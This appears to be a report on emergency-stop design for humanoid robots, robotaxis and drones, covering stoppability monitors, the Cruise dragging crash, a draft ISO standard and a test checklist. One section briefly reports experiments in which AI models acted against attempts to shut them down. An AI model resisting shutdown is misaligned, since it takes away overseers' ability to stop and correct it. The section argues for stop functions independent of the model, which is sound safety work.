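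The engineers also broke the wireless connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. But after only 12 trials, the true failure rate could still be about one in five. In a conventional Siemens system, the switches that cut motor power are estimated to fail dangerously once in 690 million hours. Nobody has established a comparable figure for the G1's balancing software, which runs on an ordinary computer.

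### Predicting whether a stop will work

An emergency stop can make a humanoid robot fall. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) simulated emergency stops from many moments in a robot's task and trained a neural network to predict which would leave the robot standing firmly on both feet. The robot could stop safely from most ordinary moments, so they concentrated on borderline ones. If the predicted chance of a safe stop drops below a threshold, the monitor triggers a stop while a safe one is still possible. A higher threshold prevents more falls but interrupts more work.

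Sometimes a controlled fall is safer than an attempt to stay upright. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to stop a simulated G1 humanoid robot, along with two networks that estimate whether the controller will succeed. Unless both networks predict success, the robot damps its joints and goes down.

In tests, the robot started from 179,650 poses taken from recordings of human movement. The stopping controller alone kept it upright 96.4% of the time and failed in almost 6,400 cases. It succeeded in more than 94% of cases below 2 metres a second, but did worse at higher speeds.

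Of the stops that the two networks approved, 99.78% succeeded. The networks approved 3.89% of the stops that were going to fail. If both figures come from the same set of trials, the networks must also have rejected about a third of the stops that would have worked, and the robot would have fallen unnecessarily each time. That could be a bad trade in a crowded aisle, where there is nowhere safe to fall.

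Long and colleagues then tested 59 clips of walking, dancing, fighting and running, and triggered each stop near the riskiest moment. The robot never failed in 45 of the clips, but in five it failed at least seven times out of ten. People often press a stop button because something is already going wrong, so these results are more informative than an average over stops at random moments.

Manufacturers have tried several ways to deal with the risk of a robot falling. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says that an earlier version of the company's humanoid, Digit, could fall if it lost contact with its external safety controller. Agility then put a separate safety computer on the robot and added a category 1 stop. Its deployed robots still work behind barriers, but the company hopes its next model won't need them. Neura Robotics told Mint that its 176-pound humanoid tries to regain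 its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. Dexmate avoids the problem by putting its robot's arms on a heavy wheeled base.

### The planned standard

BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* explains that existing standards leave a gap. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the main standard for industrial robots omits the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not cover factories. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing ISO 25785-1 to fill this gap.

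ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* defines these machines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, which makes them hard to stop. They include robots with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. The public summary does not say how they must stop. Novanta, a supplier in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the aim is to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose the methods. This makes sense while designs are changing quickly, but an outcome such as "stops without falling" means little without an agreed test and an acceptable failure rate.

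By June 2026 the standard was a committee draft, which national experts were reviewing. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports a target publication date of about May 2028. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, so manufacturers will have to comply with it for more than a year before the standard can help them show how they do so. The standard will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't apply to a humanoid in a shop or a home.

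### A car that stopped and then moved

Even a machine that can stand still without power may be dangerous if its software misjudges what has happened. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

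The robotaxi hit the woman at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise had programmed the car to move out of traffic after many kinds of collision and to stay put after others. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the software also failed to detect where the woman was and misjudged the car's own position. Pulling over would have been sensible after a scrape with another car, but it was extremely dangerous with a person under the wheels.

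A safe state therefore has to suit the situation, and the machine can choose it correctly only if its software has detected that situation. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not detect that she was trapped. The car stopped because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

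Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move again. Factories already have a similar rule. In Ding and colleagues' work cell, the controller stays locked after an emergency stop until a person clears the cause and resets the controller. A similar lock would sometimes leave a robotaxi blocking a lane after a minor collision, but in this case it would have kept the car still while somebody found out where the woman was.

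Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said the updated version would have kept the car still in the same circumstances. The update corrected the known error but left the software to decide when to move after a crash.

### When standing still is the danger

A stopped car can also cause problems. During San Francisco's blackout, a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance. Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had promoted Waymo's expansion, later backed Representative Mullin's proposed federal standards. The city's transit and public safety officials also supported them, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026).

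A firefighter blocked by a stopped robotaxi needs a way to make it move. This requires a different kind of authority from the one a stop button gives, because a car that obeys an order to move could hit someone. One option is to let the firefighter request a move while the car's software blocks any path with a person in it. But if the software can't detect everyone, as in the Cruise crash, someone beside the car also has to check around and underneath it.

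### When the connection fails

A remote stop command is no use if it can't reach the machine, so engineers have to decide in advance what the machine will do without a connection. Usually the machine checks for a regular signal and makes an emergency stop if the signal is missing for longer than a set time. If that time is too short, brief radio interference will cause needless stops, and a humanoid can fall each time it stops. If it is too long, the machine will keep moving after people have lost control of it.

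| Response to a lost connection | Where it works well | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | A wheeled robot in a clear area, or a drone during a short dropout | The robot blocks an exit, or the drone runs down its battery |
| Return to the start | A drone with spare power and a clear route | Wind, obstacles, or a starting point that has moved, such as a ship |
| Land or park nearby | A drone over an empty field, or a car beside a free kerb | People, traffic or water below the drone, or a kerb that fire engines need |
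| Continue the task | A car that can drive safely without remote help | Nobody can correct a mistake or cancel the task |

Suppose a drone loses its link 3 kilometres from home with eight minutes of battery left. In still air it flies at 12 metres a second and would get back in just over four minutes. Against a headwind of 7 metres a second, it covers only 5 metres of ground a second and runs out of power 600 metres short. The drone would do better to hover for a few seconds in case the link recovers, then calculate whether it can get home in the present wind and, if it can't, head for a landing site that someone has already checked.

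No single response to a stop command suits every machine. A wheeled warehouse robot can hold its position by switching off, but a humanoid robot has to keep balancing to stay in place. For an armed drone, the choice of response also determines whether an attack can go ahead once the operator can no longer cancel it.

### Who may give the order?

The person with the best view of a hazard often has no formal authority over the machine. A worker beside a robot, or a pedestrian who sees someone under a car, may need to act before an operator knows that anything is wrong. Besides access to the controls, they need to know how to stop the machine. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, recounts a 1981 death in which the victim's colleagues did not know how to switch the robot off.

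Stop controls that anyone can reach also invite misuse. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A robber could use an outside stop button to trap a passenger, and a prankster could make a humanoid robot fall if its stop button simply cut the power. A false stop may do little harm on a quiet pavement but serious harm on a freeway.

Police have the authority to stop traffic, but a driverless car has to recognise when they are using it. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, as Fortune reported. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to run its cars on city streets.

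A human driver would normally understand a line of patrol cars as an order to stay back. If the car's software treats them as slow vehicles to pass, the car will not follow the order. A digital message about the closure could help, but officers often have to stop traffic before anyone can send one. The car also needs to recognise gestures, barriers and police vehicles, and to wait when their meaning is unclear.

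Manufacturers and regulators can stop whole fleets, but they need accurate information to know when to do so. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit 22 days after the crash. The state's motor vehicle department said Cruise had not told it about the dragging, which it learned of from another agency. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with the state's utilities regulator found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the day after the crash. Staff meant to show officials the full video, but poor internet connections may have kept some of them from seeing it clearly, and nobody pointed out the dragging.

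Remote control over a fleet also attracts hackers. Someone who stole a manufacturer's credentials could stop thousands of cars at rush hour and block ambulances. A physical button is safer in this respect because it stops only one machine and a person has to be there to press it.

The best arrangement makes it easy to stop one machine and hard to do anything else. Anyone in immediate danger should be able to trigger a controlled stop on the spot, but this should not unlock the doors, give the person control of the steering or let them restart the machine. Stopping a fleet should require verified identity and, if time allows, a second person's approval. Police and fire crews need a quick way to move a vehicle, and the system should record who moved it.

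### Will the software accept the order?

In some experiments, AI models have acted against attempts to shut them down, and company policies now address this. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally ranks not undermining appropriate human oversight, which includes not resisting shutdown, above the models' other aims. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct would require its models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to apply a revised version from 2027.

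Training a model to accept shutdown does not guarantee that it will, so a robot's emergency stop should not depend on the model. Agility's separate safety computer can intervene if the main control system makes a bad decision. Humanoids are harder to stop safely because they need some software running to stay upright. Engineers therefore need to separate the model that chooses the robot's tasks from the controller that keeps its balance, so a person can shut down the model without making the robot fall.

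### How to test a stop function

Ding and colleagues planned 20 to 30 trials for each scenario, which is enough to find common faults. But even 30 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of about one in ten. To show that fewer than one stop in 1,000 fails, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, most of them probably in simulation. This checklist extends the Siemens tests to other machines:

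1. **Define the safe state for each stage of the task.** Ask someone who did not design the machine to find situations in which that state would hurt somebody, such as a person trapped underneath.
2. **Stop it at the worst moments.** Include top speed, sharp turns, the heaviest load and, for a walking robot, the middle of a step.
3. **Time the whole process.** Use synchronised video to measure from the press of the button to a stable standstill, and report the slowest time and longest distance as well as the averages.
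4. **Break the connection in several ways.** Switch off the transmitter, disconnect the antenna and stop the controller in separate trials.
5. **Cut all power.** Record where the machine or its load can fall, and keep people out of that area.
6. **Give the software a false picture.** Block a sensor or simulate a wrongly classified collision, using a dummy, and check that the machine does not drive off.
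7. **Try to restart it.** Releasing the button or restoring the connection should not be enough.
8. **Bring in outsiders.** Time how long an untrained bystander takes to stop the machine, and how long a firefighter takes to get it out of the way.
9. **Attack the controls.** Send forged and repeated commands, and check that access to the stop function does not allow someone to steer.
10. **Count needless stops during normal work.** If there are too many, staff may start to bypass the system.
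11. **Repeat the relevant tests after every change to the software, hardware or workplace.**
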